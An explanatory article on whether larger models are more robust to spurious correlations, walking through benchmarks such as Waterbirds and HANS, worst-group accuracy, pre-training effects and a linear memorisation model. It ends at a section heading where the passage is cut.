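# Model size and generalisation under spurious correlations

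## What is a spurious correlation, and how is robustness to it compared across model sizes?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in a model's training data without determining it, so the pattern can fail on other data. For example, cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a classifier trained on such photographs can score well by detecting grass but then mislabel a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls such a decision rule a "shortcut" because it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions.

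Researchers disagree about how model size affects robustness to spurious correlations. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that larger models did worse on rare cases when training gave those cases extra weight. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that increasing model size did no harm under ordinary training. The two teams enlarged different things and trained them differently, so comparing their results requires precise terms.

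### Core and spurious features

Much of the work on this question uses Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) so that models could use the background as a shortcut to the label. They cut birds out of photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) and pasted each one onto a picture of water (an ocean or a natural lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land.

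The bird's shape is a core feature because it determines the label and still predicts it at test time. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't affect what kind of bird is pictured. A rule that used only the background would correctly label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%.

A test set drawn at random from the same source as the training data does not show whether a model relies on such a rule. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy dataset in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. A small neural network trained on these images did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to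 chance on images where location no longer predicted the label.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Scoring a classifier separately on each group, meaning each combination of label and spurious feature, reveals the problem. Waterbirds has four groups, and LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) list their training set sizes in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The two larger groups, where the background matches the label, are the majority groups, and the other two are the minority groups.

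Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. For a classifier $h$, an input $x$ with label $y$, and a set of groups $G$,

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}}(h) = \min_{g \in G} P\big(h(x) = y \mid g\big).$$

Some papers report worst-group error, which is 100% minus this figure. Average accuracy instead multiplies the accuracy on each group by the group's share $w_g$ of the training data and adds up the results:

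$$\text{Acc}_{\text{avg}}(h) = \sum_{g \in G} w_g \, P\big(h(x) = y \mid g\big).$$

Suppose a classifier is evaluated on data with roughly the proportions of Waterbirds: 73% landbirds on land, 4% landbirds on water, 1% waterbirds on land and 22% waterbirds on water. If its accuracy on these groups is 99%, 80%, 50% and 95% respectively, its average accuracy is 0.73 × 99 + 0.04 × 80 + 0.01 × 50 + 0.22 × 95 ≈ 97%. Its worst-group accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing between two classes. Even if it misclassified every waterbird on land, its average accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point.

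In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on Waterbirds. It classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds, because the minority groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. The reported average therefore weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Without that weighting, the classifier in the worked example would score about 86%, not 97%. Group accuracies are still subject to sampling noise. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy near 50% on that group has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. In CelebA, a dataset of faces, the smallest test group has 180 images, and the standard error at that accuracy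 is nearly 4 points. A three-point difference between a small and a large model on that group may be due to chance.

### Training objectives, pre-training and fine-tuning

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

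where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts the same. The 56 waterbirds on land therefore make up 1.2% of the total on Waterbirds, and errors on them barely raise the average.

Reweighting gives examples from small groups or classes more weight in the loss. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues used a weight of $1/\hat{p}_g$, where $\hat{p}_g$ is the group's share of the training data, so that each group contributes equally. Subsampling discards examples from the large groups or classes until all are the same size. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images in each of four groups, or 224 out of 4,795.

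Many of the models are pre-trained, meaning that they are first trained on a large general dataset. LaBonte and colleagues used image networks pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, a broad collection of labelled photographs, and BERT, a language model pre-trained on books and English Wikipedia. Fine-tuning then continues training on the task being studied. A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters instead. Some experiments involve no training on the task. In zero-shot classification, a model that has learned to match images with text is given an image and a written description of each class, and the image is labelled with the class whose description matches it best. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested models in this way.

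### The benchmarks

Six datasets recur in the literature on size.

| Benchmark | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | entailment, contradiction or neutral | negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |
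| CivilComments (four groups) | toxic or not | mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no such mention |
| UrbanCars | urban or country car | background, and a second object | 8,000 | about 10 per class with both against the label |
| HANS | entailment or not | word overlap between two sentences | none (test only) | not applicable |

Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, as LaBonte and colleagues note, citing *MaskTune* (2022). They follow standard practice and report their results on the uncorrected version. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) estimates that about 4% of the labels are wrong in CUB, the source of the bird photographs. Those are species labels, so an error changes the Waterbirds label only if it confuses a landbird with a waterbird. The smallest training group has 56 images, so even a few such errors could matter.

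CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, and the task here is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is a reliable shortcut only for men, since 98% of the men in the training set are not blond, while only 24% of the women are blond. Non-blond women (71,629) and non-blond men (66,874) are almost equally common, and blond men are the only very small group.

In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Crowdworkers wrote the examples, and they used the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" disproportionately often in contradictions. Contradictions make up one third of all pairs, but 76% of pairs with one of these words in the second sentence.

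CivilComments is a set of online comments that crowdworkers marked for toxicity and for mentions of demographic identities. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, includes 450,000 of them. It crosses eight identities with the toxicity label to get 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. LaBonte and colleagues used a simpler version with four groups, based on toxicity and whether a comment mentions any identity. In that version, 58% of toxic training comments mention an identity, compared with 38% of non-toxic ones, so the correlation is much weaker than in Waterbirds. Both versions remain in use; *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), for example, takes the minimum accuracy over 16 groups. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

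Each UrbanCars image combines a car with two shortcuts, a background and another object, such as a traffic light for the city or a cow for the country. *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (2024) gives the strength of both correlations as 95%, and according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), whether the object matches the class is independent of whether the background does. So of the 4,000 training images in each class, both shortcuts match the label in about 3,610, only the background conflicts with it in 190, only the object conflicts in 190, and both conflict in 10. The two labels, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups.

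HANS is an anti-shortcut test set, meaning it includes examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to test models trained on MultiNLI. It targets three related rules of thumb that a model may use: a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words, any unbroken run of words within it, or any complete grammatical unit within it. The first, the word-overlap rule, fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". MultiNLI has 2,158 training examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. HANS has 10,000 examples for each rule, half that fit the rule and half that break it. The four models tested in the paper mostly scored below 10% on the examples that break the rules, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all of HANS is easy to misread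 because a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%.

### Three meanings of "larger"

A wider network has more units in each layer. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues varied the width of a 10-layer ResNet from 1 to 96 for CelebA. For Waterbirds, they kept a pre-trained ResNet-18 fixed and passed its output through between 1 and 10,000 random projections, with a linear classifier on top. The part of the system that processes the image therefore stayed the same size.

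Pham and colleagues varied width and depth (the number of layers) in separate experiments, with depth running from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. But standard ResNets can differ in width as well as depth. According to the specifications LaBonte and colleagues list, ResNet-50 has as many blocks in each stage as ResNet-34, but its stages are wider. The two have similar parameter counts, 21.3 million for ResNet-34 and 23.5 million for ResNet-50.

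"Larger" can also mean a bigger member of a released model family, in which width and depth usually grow together. The BERT models in the same study range from 2 layers of width 128 (4.4 million parameters) to 12 layers of width 768 (109 million). Across families, the pre-training data may change as well. The 194 released models that Sarridis and colleagues tested have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters and come from 24 different training datasets. To isolate size, the researchers selected 11 sets of models that differ in image encoder size but share the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which the model cuts an image). Without such a matched comparison, a difference in robustness between two released models could be due to size or to anything else that differs between them.

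All three kinds of growth add capacity, which is how complex a function a model can represent and fit, so parameter count, width and depth serve as proxies for it. The size at which a model can fit its whole training set, bringing training accuracy to 100%, is called the interpolation threshold. Models well past this size are over-parameterised, meaning they have more capacity than they need to fit every training example, including those from minority groups. Their training accuracy does not indicate which features they use, because a model that classifies by the bird and one that classifies by the background and memorises the exceptions both score 100%.

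The threshold depends on the data and the length of training as well as the network. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds in 2019 fitted every training image after 300 passes through the data. After one pass, the same architecture had a training accuracy of 86.2%. Parameter count alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is over-parameterised.

### Three ways for size to help

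"Size helps" can mean that the larger model has higher worst-group accuracy, a smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy, or a smaller drop in accuracy from an ordinary test set to an anti-shortcut test set. The invented figures below, in per cent, are for three models on data with the same group shares as the earlier example. The anti-shortcut set here has equal numbers of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

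| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (73%) | 81 | 92 | 99 |
| Landbirds on water (4%) | 64 | 90 | 76 |
| Waterbirds on land (1%) | 62 | 64 | 70 |
| Waterbirds on water (22%) | 79 | 90 | 96 |
| Average accuracy | 79.7 | 91.2 | 97.1 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 62 | 64 | **70** |
| Gap to average (points) | **17.7** | 27.2 | 27.1 |
| Accuracy on anti-shortcut set | 63 | 77 | 73 |
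| Drop on anti-shortcut set (points) | 16.7 | **14.2** | 24.1 |

The large model has the highest worst-group accuracy, the small model has the smallest gap, and the medium model has the smallest drop. The large model is more accurate than the small one on every group, but its gap and drop are larger because it improved most where the background agrees with the label. Both measures can therefore look better for a model that is less accurate on every group, and a classifier that guesses at random has no gap or drop. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem because it cannot fall when accuracy rises on every group. The gap and the drop are better suited to measuring how much of a model's ordinary accuracy is lost when the shortcut stops working.

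The drop in accuracy also depends on which shortcut fails in the test set. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 trained with ERM on UrbanCars reaches 98.5% accuracy on test data with the same mix as the training data. Accuracy is 8.3 points lower on images whose background conflicts with the label, 10.1 points lower where the second object does, and 61.4 points lower, at about 37%, where both do. Accuracy on the worst single group is 20.0%. Comparing two model sizes on backgrounds alone would miss most of this drop.

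## Do larger pre-trained classifiers do better on the worst group?

Under ordinary training, larger pre-trained classifiers do better than smaller ones on the worst group of some datasets and about as well on others. The broadest evidence comes from Pham and colleagues, who compared image and text classifiers of many sizes in 2021. When they trained ResNet and BERT models from scratch, size made no difference on any dataset.

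### Varying width and depth under ERM

Pham and colleagues studied the case where nobody has labelled the groups, which rules out methods that reweight them. They trained every model with ERM on four tasks: Waterbirds, MultiNLI, hair colour in CelebA, and whether a person in CelebA wears lipstick. In the lipstick task, the spurious feature is whether the person wears earrings.

To vary depth, they used ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and several VGG networks, an older family of image classifiers. To vary width, they used ResNet-18 at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its normal width, along with MobileNetV2, a compact network for small devices. For MultiNLI, they varied both the depth and the width of BERT. They trained ResNet and BERT from both pre-trained and random parameters, but VGG and MobileNetV2 only from pre-trained ones.

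The team trained the models until average training accuracy was at or close to 100%. They averaged each group's error over the last 10 passes through the data to reduce noise. They also reshuffled the training, validation and test sets, keeping the group proportions fixed, to see whether the trends held.

| Task | Smallest training group | Effect of size, pre-trained | Effect of size, from scratch |
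|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | worst-group accuracy rises steadily | none |
| MultiNLI | 1,483 of 205,357 | worst-group accuracy rises steadily | none |
| CelebA, hair colour | 1,387 of 162,770 | none | none |
| CelebA, lipstick | 4,516 of 162,770 | none | none |

The size of the smallest group does not explain why only two tasks improved. The smallest groups in MultiNLI and the hair colour task have almost the same number of examples, and each makes up less than 1% of its training set. Pham and colleagues do not explain the difference in results.

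They report that on Waterbirds, a pre-trained ResNet-152 has a worst-group error "approximately 18.39%" lower than a pre-trained ResNet-18. They do not say whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the original error. Elsewhere they list a worst-group error of 60.5% for ERM on Waterbirds, without naming the network. If that was ResNet-18's error, ResNet-152's would still be about 42% after a fall of 18.39 points, or about 49% after a proportional fall.

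Group labels seem to help much more than size. Group DRO, a training method from the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues, uses them to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Pham and colleagues compared that paper's worst-group accuracies for group DRO with their own for ERM: 84.6% against 39.5% on Waterbirds, 88.3% against 58.4% on CelebA hair colour, and 77.7% against 67.5% on MultiNLI. The two teams trained their models differently, so the comparisons are not matched. Even with ERM, the 2019 paper's ResNet-50 reached 60.0% on Waterbirds, about 20 points more than Pham and colleagues' model. Pham and colleagues recommend group DRO when group labels are available and a larger pre-trained model when they are not.

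They also repeated the random-projection experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, but with ERM. Worst-group error on Waterbirds fell as the number of projections grew, then levelled off at around 50% beyond 1,000 projections. Enlarging only the last part of the system therefore did not increase worst-group error under ERM either.

The main experiments have a weakness: all models in a series shared the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. Settings that suit ResNet-18 may not suit ResNet-152, so tuning each size separately could change the slope of the trend. The result also holds only for plain ERM. When LaBonte and colleagues re-ran the experiment with several class-balancing methods, the effect of size depended on the method.

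### Learning from the minority examples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) had already argued in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pre-training helps with text because pre-trained models generalise better from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut.

They studied two tasks, each with an anti-shortcut test set. For the first, they fine-tuned models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. For the second, they used Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 364,000 pairs of questions, where the model decides whether the two questions are paraphrases. The test set, PAWS-QQP, has 677 pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. Only about 28% of these pairs are paraphrases, so a model that labels every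 pair with many shared words a paraphrase scores about 28%.

The models were BERT and RoBERTa, each in a base and a large version. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pre-trained it on about 160 GB of text instead of 16 GB. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, from scratch | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
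| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

BERT-large beat BERT-base by 8.9 points on HANS, although the two were only 1.7 points apart on MultiNLI. RoBERTa gained 3.0 points on HANS from the larger size. Larger models had much less of an advantage on PAWS-QQP. BERT gained 4.0 points, but RoBERTa-large did worse than RoBERTa-base (with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs), and no pre-trained model clearly beat the one trained from scratch.

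Both training sets contain some examples that contradict the shortcut. In MultiNLI, Tu and colleagues found 727 pairs, less than 0.2% of the training set, where every word of the second sentence also appears in the first but the label is not entailment. In QQP, they found 247 pairs where both sentences consist of the same words but are not paraphrases.

To test whether such examples matter, they ranked all neutral and contradiction pairs in MultiNLI by word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first. They then removed increasing numbers of pairs from the top of this ranking, fine-tuned the models on what remained and tested them on HANS. As a control, they removed the same number of training examples at random.

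Removing random pairs barely changed HANS accuracy, but removing the high-overlap pairs lowered it sharply for every model. When the high-overlap pairs removed made up 6.4% of the training set (about 25,000 pairs), most pre-trained models did no better than chance, like models without pre-training. This is good evidence that the models had learned from these pairs, because the random removal rules out the loss of training data as the cause.

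The result was the same for paraphrases in a second experiment. Training BERT-base on several related datasets at once raised its PAWS-QQP accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 pairs that contradict the shortcut from QQP lowered accuracy to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Most of the benefit of the additional datasets therefore came from better use of a few hundred QQP examples.

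The number of examples a model needs depends on the pattern. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on examples like those in HANS, accuracy quickly reached 100%. With the same number of PAWS-QQP examples, nearly 12,000, the models had difficulty reaching 90%. HANS sentences come from a small number of templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS-QQP sentences average 20.7 words and have a more complex structure. The 247 examples in QQP may be too few, which would explain why model size helped so little on PAWS-QQP.

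Models also take longer to learn from minority examples. BERT-base stopped improving on MultiNLI after about three passes through the data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until around the tenth. If researchers stop training when ordinary validation accuracy levels off, their comparison can therefore underestimate how well a model would do on the minority groups.

Tu and colleagues conclude that size and additional pre-training data help especially when minority examples are scarce. Their evidence that size helps in this case is thin. In the removal test, RoBERTa-large held up only slightly better than the other models as minority examples were removed, and its size brought no benefit on PAWS-QQP. They state more firmly that pre-trained models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from the training data. On this account, a larger model may need fewer counterexamples to a shortcut but still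 needs some.

### HANS accuracy by model size

The large model in that comparison has three times as many parameters as the base model. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) covered a much wider range of sizes in *Generalization in NLI* by fine-tuning six sizes of BERT on MultiNLI. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses the same parameters in several layers. They used two training programs, a standard one from Hugging Face and one of their own.

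In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) used only the part of HANS that targets the word-overlap rule, and reported accuracy separately for examples that fit the rule and examples that break it. The figures below are median accuracies, in per cent, over six runs after six passes through MultiNLI.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | All of HANS, standard program | All of HANS, own program | Word overlap, fits rule | Word overlap, breaks rule |
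|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 97.6 | 2.7 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 51.0 | 52.3 | 63.7 | 35.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 50.4 | 51.1 | – | – |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 54.0 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 72.0 | 77.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 73.1 | 77.7 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 80.0 | 82.1 | 99.6 | 92.4 |
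| ALBERT-base | 11 | 66.6 | 69.2 | – | – |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 70.6 | 70.5 | – | – |

Among BERT models, size made no difference to overall HANS accuracy until the model was quite large. BERT-medium has nearly ten times as many parameters as BERT-tiny. It scored about 80% on MultiNLI, compared with 64% to 67% for BERT-tiny, but both were close to chance on HANS. HANS accuracy improved only at BERT-base or BERT-large, depending on the training program.

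Overall accuracy on these examples, which is roughly the mean of the last two columns, barely rose before BERT-large. It was 50% for BERT-tiny and BERT-mini, 52% for BERT-medium, 53% for BERT-base and 75% for BERT-large. BERT-mini got 35.3% of the rule-breaking examples right, compared with 2.7% for BERT-tiny, but it also got many more of the rule-fitting examples wrong. The models between BERT-tiny and BERT-large had mostly stopped answering "entailment" by default, without learning to tell the two kinds of example apart.

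This affects how to read Bandel and colleagues' main measure, the difference between the two accuracies. For BERT-base, the difference shrank from 93.7 points after one pass through the data to 18.5 after six. Bandel and colleagues interpret such a change as a sign that the model no longer uses the word-overlap rule, but BERT-base's overall accuracy on these examples rose only from about 50% to 53% over the same period. The results for BERT-large and RoBERTa are better evidence of improvement, because those models became accurate on both halves.

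Bandel and colleagues found mixed effects of size on other tasks. On PAWS-QQP, after six passes, RoBERTa-large got 23.9% of the rule-breaking pairs right, compared with 21.9% for RoBERTa-base. They also built a small test of whether models can tell if a passage answers a question, using questions that share many words with the passage even when it contains no answer. Accuracy on its rule-breaking examples rose from 32.6% to 54.6% to 72.3% across three sizes of ELECTRA, another pre-trained language model.

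Parameter count alone does not predict HANS accuracy well. ALBERT-base has fewer parameters than BERT-small but scored 16 to 18 points higher. Changing the training program changed BERT-base's accuracy by 15 points, more than the nine-point gap between BERT-base and BERT-large when Bhargava and colleagues used their own program for both. Previously published HANS results for BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%.

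Results can also vary a lot between runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) showed that models with similar accuracy on MultiNLI can differ widely on HANS. With only one run of each size, this variation could easily look like an effect of size. Bhargava and colleagues ran each model at least three times, and the gap between BERT-medium and BERT-large was far larger than the spread between runs.

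### Differences between the three HANS rules

Models do not improve equally on the three rules. In the original tests by McCoy and colleagues, BERT-base got 16% of the rule-breaking examples right for word overlap, 4% for unbroken runs of words and 16% for complete grammatical units. Its accuracy also varied by sentence type, from 39% on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists" to 0% when the two sentences only swapped subject and object.

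Later models improved most on word overlap. Tu and colleagues reported that BERT-base had an overall accuracy of 75.8% on the word-overlap part, 52.7% on runs of words and 59.1% on grammatical units, where chance is 50%. RoBERTa-base reached 88.5%, 63.9% and 70.0%. The two models are about the same size, so the difference reflects pre-training rather than size. Bhargava and colleagues combined the three rules when they reported results by size, and Bandel and colleagues tested only word overlap, so neither study shows whether size helps equally with all three.

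The training data probably explain the uneven progress. Tu and colleagues found 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI, but about 85% of them concern word overlap, which leaves only about 110 for the other two rules. Models may also learn little from some counterexamples. McCoy and colleagues, who counted 261, noted that 133 of these have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second. A model could get those 133 right with a new shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever only the first sentence contains a negation.

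McCoy and colleagues expanded the training set with 30,000 examples of the sentence types in HANS, including counterexamples to all three rules. BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, then scored about 100% on each part of HANS. Its failure after ordinary fine-tuning therefore does not show that it was too small for the task.

### Robustness at equal accuracy

Larger models usually also do better on ordinary test data, so part of any gain on harder data may reflect better performance overall. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tried to separate the two. They called one model more robust than another if, when both were equally accurate on data from the training source, it did better on data from a different source. They also measured sample efficiency, or how few training examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy.

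Two models rarely have exactly the same accuracy, so the team trained each one on subsets of different sizes and interpolated between the results. The resulting curve for each model shows its accuracy on new data at every level of ordinary accuracy. The team tuned the training settings separately for each model and subset, which avoids the weakness of the shared settings that Pham and colleagues used. The study used 14 datasets: three for natural language inference, three for sentiment analysis and eight for answering questions from a passage.

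Across five sizes of BERT, larger models needed fewer training examples on every task, but they were more robust on average only in sentiment analysis. In natural language inference and question answering, larger models did better on new data by about as much as their higher ordinary accuracy would predict.

In one case, larger models were less robust. Liu and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and tested it on IMDb reviews, which are whole paragraphs. Larger models did better on SST-2 but no better on IMDb, because size did not help them cope with longer texts. This agrees with Tu and colleagues' view that models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from their training data.

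The 14 datasets mostly test a change of subject or source, and none was designed as an anti-shortcut test set. The results therefore do not contradict the gains on HANS, where BERT-large improved by much more than its small advantage on MultiNLI would suggest. They show that a benefit on one kind of changed data may not carry over to another. Pham and colleagues did not compare models at equal average accuracy, so their worst-group results on Waterbirds and MultiNLI do not show how much of the gain is specific to the minority groups.

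A change in training can affect small and large models differently. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned six language models with 140 million to 774 million parameters to write an explanation after each answer. Within a model family, the larger models gained more robustness from this training, but it lowered HANS accuracy for both sizes of T5.

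### Fine-tuning newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are small by current standards. RoBERTa-large, the largest in the HANS table, has 355 million parameters, and fine-tuning studies from 2025 use models 20 to 30 times that size. The experiments in this section provide more evidence about the role of minority examples than about size itself.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mixtures of ordinary samples and samples involving spurious correlations. The share of samples with spurious correlations ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers kept whole types of spurious correlation out of the fine-tuning data and used them for testing. As the share rose, both models became more accurate on the held-out types but less accurate on samples without a spurious correlation.

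The gain on held-out types suggests that fine-tuning on varied counterexamples can help with shortcuts missing from the training set. This goes somewhat beyond what Tu and colleagues found in 2020, although the tasks and models are very different. The loss on other samples calls for caution, and the researchers suggest that the models may have learned new shortcuts. Because the two models come from different families, any difference between them cannot be attributed to size.

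*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and KTO, two methods that train on preferences between answers. In its synthetic tasks, either 10% or 90% of the training data contained a spurious correlation. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematical reasoning. Shortcuts in fine-tuning data can therefore still affect modern language models, but a comparison of training methods cannot show whether larger models resist them better.

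### Why only pre-trained models improved

The results of Pham and colleagues suggest that size helps mainly through what a larger network learns in pre-training. If additional capacity were enough, larger models trained from scratch should also have improved on the worst group, but they did not. On Waterbirds, this might be because 4,795 training images are too few for a model of any size to learn the shapes of birds. A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for CelebA and MultiNLI, which have more than 160,000 training examples each.

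Bandel and colleagues looked for direct evidence of such a difference. They took 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles and ranked them by how probable they were, on average, under three versions of the language model GPT-2. They then measured the perplexity of BERT and RoBERTa on the most and least probable fifths, before any fine-tuning. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. BERT-large had 4% lower perplexity than BERT-base on the probable sentences and 15% lower on the improbable ones. For RoBERTa, the differences were 8% and 33%.

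They infer that larger models already handle rare patterns better when fine-tuning begins, and that this helps them learn from rare counterexamples later. The inference is plausible but indirect. The base models already had a perplexity of about 2.5 on the probable sentences, close to the minimum of 1, which left less room for improvement. The experiment also did not test whether a model with lower perplexity on rare sentences later learns more from minority examples.

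It is still unclear whether a small model with better pre-training could do as well as a large one. Testing this would require comparing models of the same size pre-trained on different data, such as ImageNet-1k and the larger ImageNet-21k for image models. For text, the results of Tu and colleagues provide some evidence that it could. RoBERTa-base, with little more than a third as many parameters as BERT-large, scored 74.1% on HANS, while BERT-large scored 71.4%.

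## Why can a larger model do worse on the minority groups?

A larger model can do worse on the minority groups when training gives those groups extra weight. A small model can get the heavily weighted examples right only by using the core feature, whereas a large model can memorise them and use the shortcut for everything else. Sagawa and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2020 and supported it with experiments, simulations and a proof for a linear model.

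### Worst-group error under reweighting

The experiments used reweighting by group. They varied model size by changing the width of a ResNet-10 for hair colour in CelebA and the number of random projections for Waterbirds.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Size with the lowest worst-group test error | width 1 | 90 projections |
| Worst-group training error at that size | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Worst-group test error at that size | 25.6% | 26.6% |
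| Worst-group test error of models that fit all training examples | rises to over 60% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell with model size on both datasets, so choosing a model by average error would have meant choosing one that does badly on the worst group. The over-parameterised models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they classified every training example from these groups correctly. They seem to have fitted those examples using details that do not recur in new images, which is what Sagawa and colleagues mean by memorising.

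In principle, a large model could use the same patterns as the small one and memorise only the training examples that the small one gets wrong. It would then have no training error and a much lower worst-group error. A lack of capacity therefore cannot explain the result, and we need to explain why training leads to a different solution.

### Memorising in a linear model

Once a model is large enough, many settings of its parameters fit every training example equally well. Which one training reaches depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency towards some solutions over others. For linear classifiers, training is known to approach the solution with the smallest norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Every memorised example adds to the norm, so training tends towards solutions that memorise little.

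Sagawa and colleagues made this precise with a simple data model. Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either 1 or −1. On Waterbirds, $y$ would be the kind of bird and $a$ the background. The two agree in the $n_{\text{maj}}$ majority examples and disagree in the $n_{\text{min}}$ minority examples. The input consists of one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

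$$x_{\text{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right).$$

The noise features carry no information about the label. They represent the incidental details that distinguish each training image from the others. The classifier is linear, with one weight per feature, so $N$ determines its size.

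When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost at right angles. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights therefore changes the score of that example and hardly affects any other. If $\alpha_i$ is the multiple for example $i$, the squared norm of the whole classifier is roughly

$$\|w\|^2 \approx w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \sum_i \alpha_i^2 .$$

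An example counts as memorised when its $\alpha_i$ is large, and each one adds its own term to the sum.

With enough noise features, the training data become separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Among all such choices, the max-margin classifier keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \; \min_i \; y_i \,(w \cdot x_i).$$

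Up to scale, this is the same as finding the smallest-norm $w$ for which $y_i (w \cdot x_i) \geq 1$ on every example.

### Why reweighting stops working

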